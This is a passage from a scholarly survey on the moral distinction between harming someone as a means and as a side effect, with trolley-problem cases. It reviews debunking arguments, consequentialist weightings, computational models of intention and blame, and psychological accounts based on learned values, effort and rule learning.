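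A drawback of this reply is that the revised doctrine has to judge two pilots' acts alike if they drop the same bombs on the same factory, one to destroy it and the other to terrify the people living nearby. The same justification is available for both acts. A supporter who wants to condemn only the second must hold that intention itself affects permissibility. Nelkin and Rickless defend the doctrine against attacks on principles of that kind, but anyone who takes this route must still explain why the greedy bystander may flip the switch.

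Scanlon's distinction also makes surveys harder to use as moral evidence. Participants who call an action impermissible may partly be expressing disapproval of the person who would do it, even when researchers ask only about the action.

### Debunking the judgements

The psychologist Joshua Greene, who led the experiments on personal force, and the philosopher Peter Singer have argued that what Greene calls characteristically deontological judgements deserve little trust. An example is the judgement that it is wrong to push one person to save five. Greene hypothesises that emotional processes drive such judgements, while slower reasoning drives judgements that favour the better outcome.

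As Berker reconstructs their main argument, Greene and Singer claim that the emotional response depends on whether a harm is personal, as a push is, that this makes no moral difference, and that the judgements resulting from the response therefore have no force. Singer suggests that the response evolved because, for most of human history, people could only hurt each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. He sees no reason why killing someone in a way that was possible a million years ago should be worse than killing with more recent technology.

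Berker first dismisses some simpler versions of the argument. Emotion does not automatically make a judgement unreliable. Calling the emotional response a crude shortcut assumes that we already know the right answers and can see that the response gets them wrong. Evolution presumably also shaped the tendency to favour better outcomes, so an evolutionary origin is no reason to distrust only the emotional response.

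Berker's objections to the main argument begin with the evidence. Greene and colleagues originally classed a harm as personal if the agent creates a new threat that causes serious bodily harm to a particular person. Pushing the turntable in Kamm's case fits this description, yet she finds it permissible. Greene has since admitted that the classification was wrong. Later work by Greene and colleagues suggests that personal force combined with intention matters, but Berker has doubts about that too. Participants who refused to assume that the five would certainly survive were also more likely to object to the killing, so some participants were not judging the scenario as written.

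A correct description of what people respond to might also make it seem more morally relevant. Few philosophers think that using bare hands makes a killing worse, but "he used someone's body without consent" is a much more serious complaint than "he was standing close by". Berker adds that judgements that favour the better outcome could have a similar fault, since they may ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the five who benefit are not the person who is harmed.

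Berker's most important objection is that the neuroscience does not help justify the conclusion. The argument depends on a claim about which features matter morally, which brain scans cannot establish, and it would be just as plausible without the word "emotional". Greene (2010) responded to the critique in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, and published a further article on the subject in 2014. Königs (2018) reports that Greene has modified his argument several times and has gone to some lengths to show why his empirical work is relevant to ethics.

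Showing that personal force is morally irrelevant would not refute the claim that means matter. Even when nobody touches or pushes anyone, people object somewhat more to harm used as a means than to harm caused as a side effect. To debunk that judgement, Greene and Singer would have to show that using a person as a means is morally irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

A different finding is a more serious problem for the argument from cases. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People may be inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death, although it does no more to save the flower than the death in the switch case does to save the five. If people call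 the harm intended because they already disapprove, their descriptions cannot independently support the doctrine. Cushman and Young's harmless scenarios are some evidence against this explanation, because people still saw means as more intended than side effects in them.

### Counting the means as part of the outcome

Consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best outcome, can take all of these judgements into account. If using someone as a means is bad, they can count it as a bad feature of the outcome, alongside the deaths. This relies on the wide sense of "outcome", which includes how people died. Philosophers call the general strategy consequentializing.

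Suppose that each death has a value of −1, and that killing someone as a means adds a further −10:

value = −(number of deaths) − 10 × (number of killings as a means)

In the switch case, acting has a value of −1 and refraining −5, so the agent should act. In the footbridge case, pushing has a value of −11 and refraining still −5, so the agent should not push. If 12 people were on the track instead of five, refraining would have a value of −12, and pushing would be better. The formula therefore preserves both the weaker doctrine, on which saving enough lives can justify using someone, and the rule that people should bring about the best outcome.

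The formula fails when killing one person would prevent more killings of the same kind. For example, five heirs might be driving to a family dinner, where each plans to poison a different relative for the inheritance. The only way to stop them is to push a bystander off a bridge in front of their car, which will kill only him. Pushing him has a value of −11, while refraining allows five killings as a means, which total −55, so the formula recommends pushing him.

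Many people who object to using others think that the push would still be wrong. Thomson held that nobody has to kill one person to stop someone else from killing five, and that doing so is not always permissible. Foot worried that without such a limit, a murderer could make it our duty to kill an innocent person just by credibly threatening to kill two. A larger penalty would not make refraining the better option. If the penalty is p instead of 10, pushing has a value of −(1 + p) and refraining has a value of −5(1 + p), which is always five times as bad.

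The values forbid the push only if they depend on who is acting. If the extra −10 applies only to the agent's own killings, the heirs' five murders count as five ordinary deaths for the person on the bridge. Refraining then has a value of −5 for that person, which is better than the −11 for pushing. For each heir, the extra penalty applies to his own planned murder.

A penalty on all the agent's own killings conflicts with Thomson's judgement about another of her cases. Here the surgeon has poisoned his five patients to inherit from them and now repents. He can save them only by killing the young man for his organs. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people as a means, and if he operates, he will have killed one. The penalty would therefore favour operating, but Thomson thinks he must not. To match her judgement, the penalty must also depend on time and apply only to a killing that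 the agent would commit now.

| Killings that get the extra −10 | The heirs: push or refrain | The surgeon: operate or refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's | −11 or −55 | −11 or −55 |
| Only the agent's own | −11 or −5 | −11 or −55 |
| Only those the agent would commit now | −11 or −5 | −11 or −5 |

The values in the bottom row match Thomson's verdict in both cases, but they no longer rank outcomes the same way for everyone. Two people who are each about to kill someone would rank the same pair of deaths in opposite orders. Critics can fairly ask whether this explains the constraint or just restates it with numbers chosen to fit. Thomson explained more directly why the present matters. An agent can choose only among the options open to him now, and the surgeon cannot now choose never to have poisoned anyone.

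The switch, loop and footbridge cases cannot distinguish between the three rows, because only one person can act in each and he has not harmed anyone beforehand. A model could therefore learn a moral weight for harm as a means from these cases and match people's choices without showing whether they want to minimise such harm overall or avoid committing it themselves.

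## Computing whether a harm was intended

A model must identify which harms are means before it can apply a moral weight to them. Some models are designed to calculate this from what causes what in the scenario and what the agent wants, so that nobody has to label the harms by hand.

### One action, two possible plans

The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed in 2007 and 2011 that people break a described action down into an act tree. A line runs from the agent's first movement, through the means, to the goal, and side effects branch off it. In the switch case, the line runs from flipping the switch to saving the five, and the one person's death branches off as a side effect.

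The events alone do not determine which tree is right. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) points out that someone who flips the switch could be trying to kill the one person, with the rescue as a side effect. The same events would then happen from the same causes, but the rescue and the death would swap places in the tree. Mikhail proposed that people presume good intentions, so when an action has a good effect and a bad one, they assume the agent was aiming at the good one unless they learn otherwise.

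### The removal test

The 2015 model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues uses an influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, such as whether to flip the switch. State nodes are events, such as which track the trolley takes and whether it hits or kills anyone. Utility nodes hold the value the agent puts on those events. Arrows show which nodes affect which.

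The model assumes that the agent is rational and first finds the agent's best policy. A policy is a choice for every decision node, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Any departure from the default, such as flipping a switch instead of leaving it alone, slightly lowers the utility.

The model next identifies the best outcome the agent foresees. For each complete course of events that could follow from the best policy, it multiplies total utility by probability, then selects the one with the highest product. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this definition optimistic because it ignores backup plans. It also has a flaw when every possibility is bad. If a policy has a 90% chance of a result worth −1 and a 10% chance of one worth −5, the products are −0.9 and −0.5, so the definition selects the result that is both worse and less likely. This problem does not arise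 in the switch case, where the result of acting is certain.

The last step separates intended events from side effects. The model removes an event from the diagram and finds the best policy again. If the best policy changes, the agent's choice depended on the event, so the event was intended. Otherwise, it was a side effect. Sometimes the policy changes only when several events are removed together, so the model tests sets of events. Each set must be as small as possible, because otherwise any irrelevant event could count as intended by being grouped with one that mattered.

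Suppose the agent values saving the five people at 5 and the death of the one at −1. We can subtract 0.05 for flipping the switch. That figure comes from *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), a doctoral thesis that extends the model.

| Case | What the test removes | Flip | Refrain | Best choice | Verdict on the removed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Nothing | 3.95 | 0 | Flip | |
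| Switch | The rescue of the five | −1.05 | 0 | Refrain | Intended |
| Switch | The collision and the death | 4.95 | 0 | Flip | Side effect |
| Loop | Nothing | 3.95 | 0 | Flip | |
| Loop | The death, but not the collision | 4.95 | 0 | Flip | Not intended |
| Loop | The collision | −0.05 | 0 | Refrain | Intended |

In the loop case, if the boxcar did not hit the man on the loop, it would kill the five whether or not the agent flipped the switch. Flipping it would then achieve nothing, and the small penalty for acting would make refraining the better choice. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Without the penalty, the two options would tie and the test would have no clear answer.

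The model also handles plans with more than one step. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed a "side-side track" case with a second switch. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and nobody is on a third track that branches off the side track. The first switch sends the trolley towards the five, and the second sends it onto the empty track, so the best policy is to flip both, and nobody dies. By the removal test, the agent intends to save the one person, who is the reason for flipping the first switch, and the five, who are the reason for flipping the second.

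### From intention to permissibility

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine intention with the number of lives saved. Let h be the probability, from an observer's point of view, that the agent intended to harm someone. Δ is again the expected number of lives saved minus the number lost. The model calculates a permissibility score from each and takes a weighted average:

intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (1 − h − 0.7)))

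lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × Δ))

P(permissible) = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The 7 sets how steeply the intention score changes, and the 0.7 makes the score 0.5 when an observer is 70% sure that the agent did not intend harm. The lives score comes from the formula that gave 0.77 for all three trolley cases.

Suppose an action saves a net four lives, and h takes one of two values chosen only for illustration. If h is 0.05, the intention score is 0.85, and the permissibility is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.84. If h is 0.9, the intention score falls to about 0.01 and the permissibility to about 0.17. Two actions that save the same number of lives can therefore differ greatly in permissibility, which was impossible with the lives score alone.

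Under the removal test, the agent in the loop case intends the collision but not the death, so someone has to decide whether being hit by a trolley is itself a harm before applying the formula. If it is, h is 1 and the permissibility is 0.16. If only death counts, the loop case gets the same score as the switch case. Neither result is close to the 56% approval that Hauser and colleagues found for Ned, who relies on a man's body to slow the train. The formula would give 56% only if h were about 0.3. An exact match would be surprising because the constants come from other data, but nothing in the removal test justifies choosing 0.3.

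In the footbridge case, the large person's collision with the boxcar would pass the removal test just as the collision on the loop does, and Δ is again 4. The formula doesn't represent personal force, so it gives the two cases the same score, although people judge pushing much more harshly.

### What the agent might want

The removal test gives a yes-or-no answer when the agent's desires are known. Observers of a real action have to guess those desires, so the model simulates many possible agents with different desires, computes what each would do, and keeps those who would have acted as the observed agent did. The share of these remaining agents who intended harm is h.

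The fitted model assigns a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, there is a separate 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. The value of each group depends on its size and on random noise, so even a well-meaning agent sometimes favours the smaller group. The table applies these numbers to an agent who diverts a trolley from five strangers to one. It assumes that the noise follows an exponential distribution and ignores the small penalty for acting.

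| What the agent wants | Share of all agents | Chance of flipping | Share of all agents who want this and flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 0.812 | 0.83 | 0.677 |
| The five to live and the one to die | 0.043 | 1 | 0.043 |
| Everyone to die | 0.102 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| The five to die and the one to live | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |

About 74% of the imagined agents flip the switch, and 6% flip it intending to kill, so h is 0.06 / 0.74, or about 0.08. Agents in the second row have two reasons to flip the switch, each sufficient on its own. They would still flip it if either reason were removed, but not if both were, so the test counts both the rescue and the death as intended.

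If the agent instead saves one stranger and two others die as a result, the same calculation gives an h of 0.29. If the one person saved is the agent's brother, h falls to about 0.12. The fitted model assigns a 55% probability to the agent following a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case the brother counts as much as 30 strangers. Love for the brother then explains a choice that would otherwise suggest malice. Participants in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' experiment likewise judged saving the stranger highly impermissible but saving the brother permissible.

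Levine and colleagues tested directly whether people presume good intentions. They gave participants the switch case, in which Hank diverts a train from five people to one. Some participants learned nothing about Hank's intention, some learned that he intended to save the five, and some learned that he intended to kill the one. All then said whether his action was permissible and chose between two explanations for it, that he wanted to save the five or that he wanted to kill the one. After exclusions, there were 169 participants.

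| What participants learned about Hank | Said he acted to save the five | Found his action permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 60 (98%) | 72% |
| He intended to save the five | 53 of 54 (98%) | 78% |
| He intended to kill the one | 18 of 55 (33%) | 49% |

People who learned nothing answered much like people who learned that Hank meant well. In a Bayesian analysis, the evidence favoured no difference between these two groups by about 15 to 1 for intention and nearly 4 to 1 for permissibility. The evidence for permissibility is only moderate, and given the gap of six percentage points, a small effect is still possible.

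A third of the people who learned that Hank intended to kill still said that he acted to save the five. The presumption may be strong enough to survive contrary information, or some participants may have missed that information. About half of the whole group found his action permissible, which suggests that many people will allow someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The 2015 formula underestimates this proportion. It gives 0.21 if we assume that everyone was 67% sure Hank intended harm, and 0.39 if we assume that a third were certain he meant well and the rest were certain he did not. With only 55 people in the group, 0.39 could be right.

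Participants who learned nothing might have inferred the agent's intention partly from the number of deaths. Someone who wanted people dead could have left the switch alone and let five die, so flipping it is evidence of a wish to save lives. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' experiment suggests that the numbers are not the full explanation, because participants were more likely to say that the agent had acted to save than to kill in every configuration tested, including those where he saved one person and killed five.

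Presuming good intentions does not excuse the agent in the loop case, because it establishes only that his goal is to save the five. Under the removal test, he still intends the collision, since he cannot save them without it.

### Testing the model

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 versions of the switch case. Each track held either the agent's brother or one, two or five strangers, and at least one track always held a single person. The researchers ran a larger experiment but report only the part in which the agent flipped the switch. Participants said whether flipping it was permissible, whether he did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to avoid killing those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether he probably believed that all lives have equal value or that only loved ones should be valued.

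People found flipping the switch more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. They approved of it less when it killed the agent's brother than when it killed a stranger, and they approved less of saving the brother as the number of deaths rose. They also inferred from the agent's choice that he put loved ones first if he saved his brother, or valued all lives equally if he killed him.

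The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A simpler version, with three adjustable numbers describing the agent's desires and norms, reached 0.95.

However, the fit does not test the difference between means and side effects. All 11 versions used the switch layout, in which the plan works without anyone on the side track. An agent could therefore intend a death only by wanting it for its own sake, so h measured suspicion of malice rather than the use of someone as a means. A model that could not represent the loop might have fit the judgements equally well. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on Mikhail's finding that people approve of it less than the switch case. Their model matches the direction of that difference, but they did not test whether it matches the size.

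Kleiman-Weiner's thesis tests a revised version on 58 scenarios in three studies.

| Study | Participants | What varied | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | 202 | Who was on each track | 0.97 |
| Side-side track | 198 | The number on the side track and the chance that the second switch was broken | 0.96 |
| Equipment | 245 | The number on each track and the position of some valuable equipment | 0.93 |

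In all three, the agent sometimes acted and sometimes did nothing. People generally judged doing nothing more permissible, except on the side-side track when the second switch was certain to work. Acting could then save everyone, and people judged it extremely impermissible to let the person on the main track die.

Uncertainty about the second switch gave the agent another possible excuse. Someone who risks five lives to save one might want the five dead, or might be willing to gamble on saving everybody. Participants inferred that the agent was a risk-taker if he took the risk and cautious if he did not. If they thought he did not want to kill the people on the side track, they also expected him to flip the second switch.

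In the equipment study, the agent owned a train company and had equipment worth over 20 million dollars on one of the tracks. In one version, he diverted the train away from one man and the equipment and onto five men. Participants thought he wanted to save the equipment, not to save the one man or kill the five. When an action saved more people and also saved the equipment, they tended to assume he had acted for the right reason. Overall, the equipment made his actions seem only slightly less permissible.

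The thesis also has a new permissibility formula. Kleiman-Weiner writes it in several steps, but for actions that cause harm it simplifies to:

P(permissible) = (1 − h) × s / (1 + g)

Here s is the probability that the agent intended to help, and g is the difference in expected utility between the best available action and the one the agent chose. If the agent kills two strangers to save one, g is 1, so the permissibility cannot exceed 0.5. When the agent seems to follow an accepted norm of putting loved ones first, g is calculated from the agent's own values, so saving a brother may not count as a failure to minimise harm.

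Kleiman-Weiner describes the doctrine of double effect as a special case of this more general theory. But whenever an observer is certain that the agent intended harm, h is 1 and the permissibility is 0, however many lives the action saves. The formula is therefore closer to the absolute version of the doctrine than to the weaker one. It would predict that nobody approves in the loop case if the collision counts as a harm, but none of the three studies included that case.

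The model predicts new judgements well within the kinds of scenario tested. Kleiman-Weiner repeatedly fitted it to half of the data and predicted the other half, with an average correlation of 0.94. A rival model that only weighted cues, such as the number of people on each track, reached 0.71. It had 96 adjustable parameters, while the intention model had four. Reasoning about desires and plans seems to explain how people's different answers relate to one another, though these studies did not vary whether a victim was used as a means.

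### Formal definitions of intention and blame

The removal test relies on an influence diagram, but the idea behind it is more general. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses causal models instead. In a causal model, variables represent events, and equations describe how some variables determine others. The agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work and a utility to each complete state of the world.

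The new definition fixes an event at the value the action would have given it, rather than deleting the event. The agent intends the event if they would no longer have a reason to act were it going to happen anyway. A man who would flip the switch even if the one person were going to die anyway does not intend that person's death. He would not flip it if the five were already safe, so he does intend their rescue.

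More exactly, an agent intends to affect an event by doing action a if the event belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

1. If every event in the set is fixed at the value a would give it, some alternative action is at least as good as a.
2. No smaller set within it has this property.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to show why the test must consider sets of outcomes. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he cares only about killing Rufus, Sibella's death is a side effect. But suppose he wants both dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would still plant it if just one of them were going to die anyway, so testing one death at a time would wrongly suggest that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so he intended both deaths.

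The verdict can also depend on which alternatives are included in the test. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or another that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 after the running cost. If he would get the five schools anyway, the second programme would give him those and five clinics, worth 9 after the cost, so he would switch. If he would get the four clinics anyway, he would still choose the first. By this test, he therefore intends to support schools but not clinics. If the only alternative were to do nothing, he would count as intending both, which seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives, and they suggest including a default action or one that society regards as moral.

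The definition gives different verdicts on the loop case depending on how the modeller divides up events. One model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping. The collision causes both the death and the stop, so the agent intends the collision but not the death. Another model has a single variable for the man's death, which stops the trolley, so the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The definition therefore leaves the philosophical problem of closeness unsolved, because the modeller has to choose the variables before applying it.

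The same difficulty arises in an example without harm. A student studies because it will bring good grades, which will bring a job. She assigns a value of 10 to the grades, 10 to the job and −1 to studying. If she were certain to get good grades, she would also get the job, so she would not study. The smallest set contains only the grades, so by this test she does not intend to get the job, although the job would have been reason enough to study. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades fixes the problem, but only a modeller who already knew the right answer would think of adding it.

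Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent whose action could have several outcomes intends the best one he considers possible. This correctly implies that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. But it also has the awkward implication that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that "hopes" would be a better word in such cases.

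Intention is all or nothing under this definition, while blameworthiness comes in degrees from 0 to 1. To measure how blameworthy action a is for a bad outcome, the definition compares it with each alternative b:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of b) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is after a than after b, or 0 if it is no more likely. The extra cost is how much more b would cost the agent than a, or 0 if b would cost no more. The modeller chooses N, which must exceed the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The final degree of blameworthiness is the highest value obtained for any alternative to a.

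Suppose Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and he does nothing. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and would survive if Bob acted, so δ is 1. If the cost of Bob's life is 90 and N is 100, Bob's blameworthiness is only 0.1. If the cost of saving Tom were close to 0, Bob's blameworthiness would be close to 1.

By this measure, someone who flips the switch to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one, who would otherwise have lived. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that many people would say "responsible" here rather than "blameworthy". The degree of blameworthiness is the same in the switch and loop cases, so only the separate judgement of whether the death was intended can distinguish them.

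An all-or-nothing definition of intention can still lead to graded moral judgements. Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, suggests that uncertainty about other people's mental states may partly explain why our judgements come in degrees even though many moral theories consist of absolute rules. The 2015 formula works this way, since h represents an observer's doubt about a yes-or-no fact. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not propose a formula that combines intention with blameworthiness, because they think it is unclear how to do so.

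## Other explanations of the sensitivity to means

The removal test assumes that people work out which events a plan depends on. Psychologists have proposed other reasons why people might object to harming someone as a means, including an emotional reaction to pushing, values learned from past punishments, the effort an agent spends and the way children learn rules. The loop case is a difficult test for all of them, because the agent flips the same switch as in the switch case and the same number of people die.

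### Emotion and reasoning

According to Greene's dual-process theory, an automatic emotional response to personal harm competes with slower reasoning that favours saving more lives. The switch case provokes little emotion, but the footbridge case provokes a strong response that reasoning only sometimes overrides.

The original theory predicts no difference between the switch and loop cases, because the agent deflects an existing threat in both and neither harm counts as personal. But people approve less of acting in the loop case.

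The later experiments by Greene and colleagues, in which personal force mattered only when the harm was intended, make the theory more accurate but more complicated. An emotional response can follow this pattern only if something has already identified the harm as a means. Cushman (2013) argues in *Action, Outcome, and Value* that both processes must handle information and motivate people, so "emotion" and "cognition" are poor names for them.

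Some of the evidence for two processes comes from studies of the brain. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps bring emotion into decisions, are more willing than others to approve of personal harms that save more lives. Raising people's serotonin with a drug makes them less willing to approve of such harms. Both findings are specific to personal cases like the footbridge.

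The theory also predicts that people will approve of sacrificing one person more often if they think harder, and less often if something stops them from thinking. A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies of this prediction, from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in total. The researchers in these studies had influenced people's thinking in four ways:

- giving them a second task, such as memorising a pattern of dots
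- tiring or stressing them beforehand, for example by keeping them awake
- encouraging or discouraging careful thought, often with direct instructions
- making them answer quickly or wait before answering

The pooled standardized difference between the more and less reflective groups was 0.06 in the predicted direction (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). If judgements follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 means that the average person in the more reflective group approves of the sacrifice more strongly than 52% of the less reflective group do. Even at the top of the interval, the figure would be only 55%.

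The effect should have been clearest in personal dilemmas, but it was only 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) there. Small studies that contradicted the theory also seemed to be missing from the published literature. One standard correction for this reduced the overall estimate to −0.02, and another gave −0.11, though the second tends to overcorrect.

One possible defence is that some of the manipulations failed to change how people thought. Studies with a successful manipulation check found a significant effect of 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21), but this estimate is still small and is not corrected for missing studies. Another possible defence is that ordinary dilemmas force a choice between two principles, so they cannot measure the strength of each one separately. Some researchers therefore add scenarios in which acting would do more harm than good, to estimate a person's concern for outcomes separately. In 12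 studies of this kind, encouraging reflection increased that concern by 0.11, but the effect was not significant (−0.01 to 0.23).

These results weaken the claim that slower thinking makes people favour better outcomes. They are less relevant to why people object to harm as a means, because the analysis measured approval of sacrificing someone and did not compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect.

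### Learned values of actions

Cushman proposes replacing the contrast between emotion and reasoning with a contrast between two ways of assigning value. He takes these from research on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards and punishments.

A model-based learner builds a causal model of the world and chooses an action by predicting and comparing the results of each option. This allows flexible decisions but takes a lot of computation. A model-free learner stores only a value for each action in each kind of situation. The value is based on what followed the action in the past, but the learner keeps no record of why the value is high or low.

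Suppose a child pushes other children in the playground. Each push makes someone cry, and an adult then punishes the pusher, which is worth −10. The child learns a value for each of the two steps, the push and the crying, using the same rule:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward now + value of the next step − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than the stored value predicted. The learning rate is 0.5, and both values start at 0. Pushing brings no reward or punishment by itself, and nothing of value follows the punishment.

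| After push number | Value of pushing | Value of the crying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −5 | −8.75 |

On the first push, the child has no reason to expect anything bad, so only the crying gets a negative value. On the second push, half of that value passes back to the push, which now has a value of 0 + 0.5 × (−5 − 0) = −2.5. After the third push, the value of pushing is −5.

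Years later, the same person considers the footbridge case. In a causal model of the scenario, pushing saves a net four lives, so its outcome is worth 4. The stored value of pushing someone is still −5, because it depends on past experience and not on what this push would achieve. If the two values add up, pushing is worth −1 and refraining is worth 0. Flipping a switch has rarely led to punishment, so its stored value is about 0 and its total in the switch case is about 4.

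Animals show the same persistence. In a well-known experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food, then eat until they no longer want any. When researchers put them back in the box, the rats sometimes still press the lever. Under other conditions they stop, which suggests that rats can learn in both ways.

People also dislike performing some actions that look harmful, even when they know nobody will be hurt. In an experiment by Cushman and others, participants simulated harmful actions, such as shooting a person with a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion, and did so more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that didn't simulate harm. If the thought of a bad outcome had caused the reaction, watching should have caused it too.

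This aversion also predicts how people judge others. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish feelings about actions from feelings about outcomes. According to Cushman, people rated how upset they would feel about, for example, stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a footballer break his leg. Those who were more upset by harmless versions of violent actions were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they did the two tasks two years apart. How upset they were by injuries predicted these judgements weakly or not at all. The evidence is correlational, so something else about these people could explain both responses.

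Most people have never pushed anyone off a bridge or shot anyone, but they can also learn values by watching others or being told what happens. Cushman notes that stored values depend on the situation, since swinging a hammer at a nail is fine and swinging it at a shin is not. If the footbridge is a new situation, the value of pushing someone there must come from some resemblance to the playground, and the theory does not specify how to measure resemblance or how much is enough.

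So far, the account explains the footbridge case but not the loop case, because flipping a switch should have the same stored value in both the switch and loop cases. Cushman solves this by treating the choice of a subgoal as a kind of action. Someone making coffee adopts the subgoal of getting milk, and can learn that adopting it tends to go well. People likewise learn that adopting the subgoal of harming a person tends to end badly. The plan in the loop case includes that subgoal, while the plan in the switch case includes only diverting the boxcar.

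With this addition, the account predicts less approval for the loop case and still less for the footbridge case, which is the order found in all 42 countries. But the learner now has to represent the plan and recognise the collision as one of its steps, which is what the removal test calculates. So the theory explains why people dislike the use of harm as a means more than it explains how they identify it. It also has the closeness problem, because the agent could describe his subgoal as "stop the boxcar with something heavy", which has no history of punishment.

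### Effort and causation

*Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) presents a different model, meant to explain how people judge actions that they see rather than read about. It proposes that people use the physical effort involved to infer what an agent wants, and also consider how far the agent caused the harm.

The starting point is that a rational agent will pay a cost only for something worth more:

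utility = reward from the result − cost of the action

Someone who runs across a field to shove another person into a fire must want the result more than someone who gives a slight nudge. The observer cannot see the desire directly, so the model uses effort to estimate it. In an earlier draft, Sosa and colleagues made the negative judgement proportional to the total effort over time:

badness ∝ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

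Here c₁ is the effort the agent's action takes at the first moment, c₂ the effort at the second, and so on until the scene ends at moment T. The model calculates effort from the forces in a physics simulation and counts only the effort that goes into causing the harm. Running in circles beforehand, for example, does not count.

The experiments used short animations of a blue agent, a green victim and a red fireball that burns the victim but not the agent. The victim cannot see the fireball. For example, the agent might push the victim into the fireball in one clip and push the fireball into the victim in another. In the first experiment, 46 people compared 11 pairs of clips and said which agent behaved worse. They chose the agent that exerted more effort 79% of the time, and a majority chose that agent in ten of the 11 pairs.

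In the second experiment, 83 people watched 17 clips. About half rated the agent's effort, and the rest made moral judgements. Simulated effort correlated at 0.91 with the effort ratings, and a combination of rated effort and simulated causation also correlated at 0.91 with the moral judgements.

The third experiment had 20 clips and 233 participants, 24 of whom failed an attention check. Each participant rated either effort, causation, how responsible the agent was, or how bad the agent's behaviour was. The table shows how closely different predictors matched the average ratings.

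| Predictor | Correlation with badness | Correlation with responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Rated effort | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Rated causation | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Both ratings | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Eight visual features, such as distance and contact | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Judgements of badness depended almost entirely on effort, while judgements of responsibility depended on both effort and causation. This resembles Cushman's earlier finding that causing harm matters more for blame than for wrongness.

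The high correlations with badness use other people's ratings of effort. The effort that the model simulates correlated with badness at only 0.72 in both the second and third experiments, while a much simpler cue, whether the agent was moving, reached 0.92 and 0.88. Rated effort predicted held-out individual ratings better than the eight visual features did. However, the analysis let the influence of effort vary from person to person, and not that of the visual features, which may account for some of that advantage.

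None of the clips involved sacrificing one person to save others, so applying the model to trolley cases is an extrapolation. The agent exerts the same effort in the switch and loop cases and causes one death in each, so the model predicts the same judgement for both. Pushing a large person off a bridge takes far more effort, so the model predicts harsher judgement of the footbridge case. But that effort could show a strong desire to save five people as easily as a desire to kill one. The model can't distinguish these desires because none of its scenes includes a person to rescue.

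The model still relies on mental states, because the purpose of the effort has to be known before the effort can be added up. If a man knocks someone off a bridge while running to a switch, his running does not count as effort spent on harm. That fits people's milder judgement of such collisions, but the model needs a separate account of how intention is determined.

An earlier approach, moral kinematics, explains judgements by visible features such as contact and motion rather than by mental states. In experiments with videos, people thought it worse to act on the victim than on the harmful object, and worse to set an object moving than to redirect a moving one. These differences also separate the footbridge case from the switch case, but they do not separate the loop case from the switch case, because the agent redirects a moving boxcar in both.

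### Learning narrow rules from examples

Alternatively, people may object to certain acts because they have learned rules about acts. In *Rational rules*, Nichols calls a rule act-based if it forbids causing a consequence but doesn't forbid letting it happen. "Don't make a mess" is act-based, but a rule that also required children to clean up other people's messes would be about the outcome.

Children rarely hear anyone explain how far a rule extends. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues suggest in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that children work this out using the size principle, which also helps explain how people learn words. When two hypotheses fit the examples, each example makes the narrower one more probable, because the example is more likely if that hypothesis is true.

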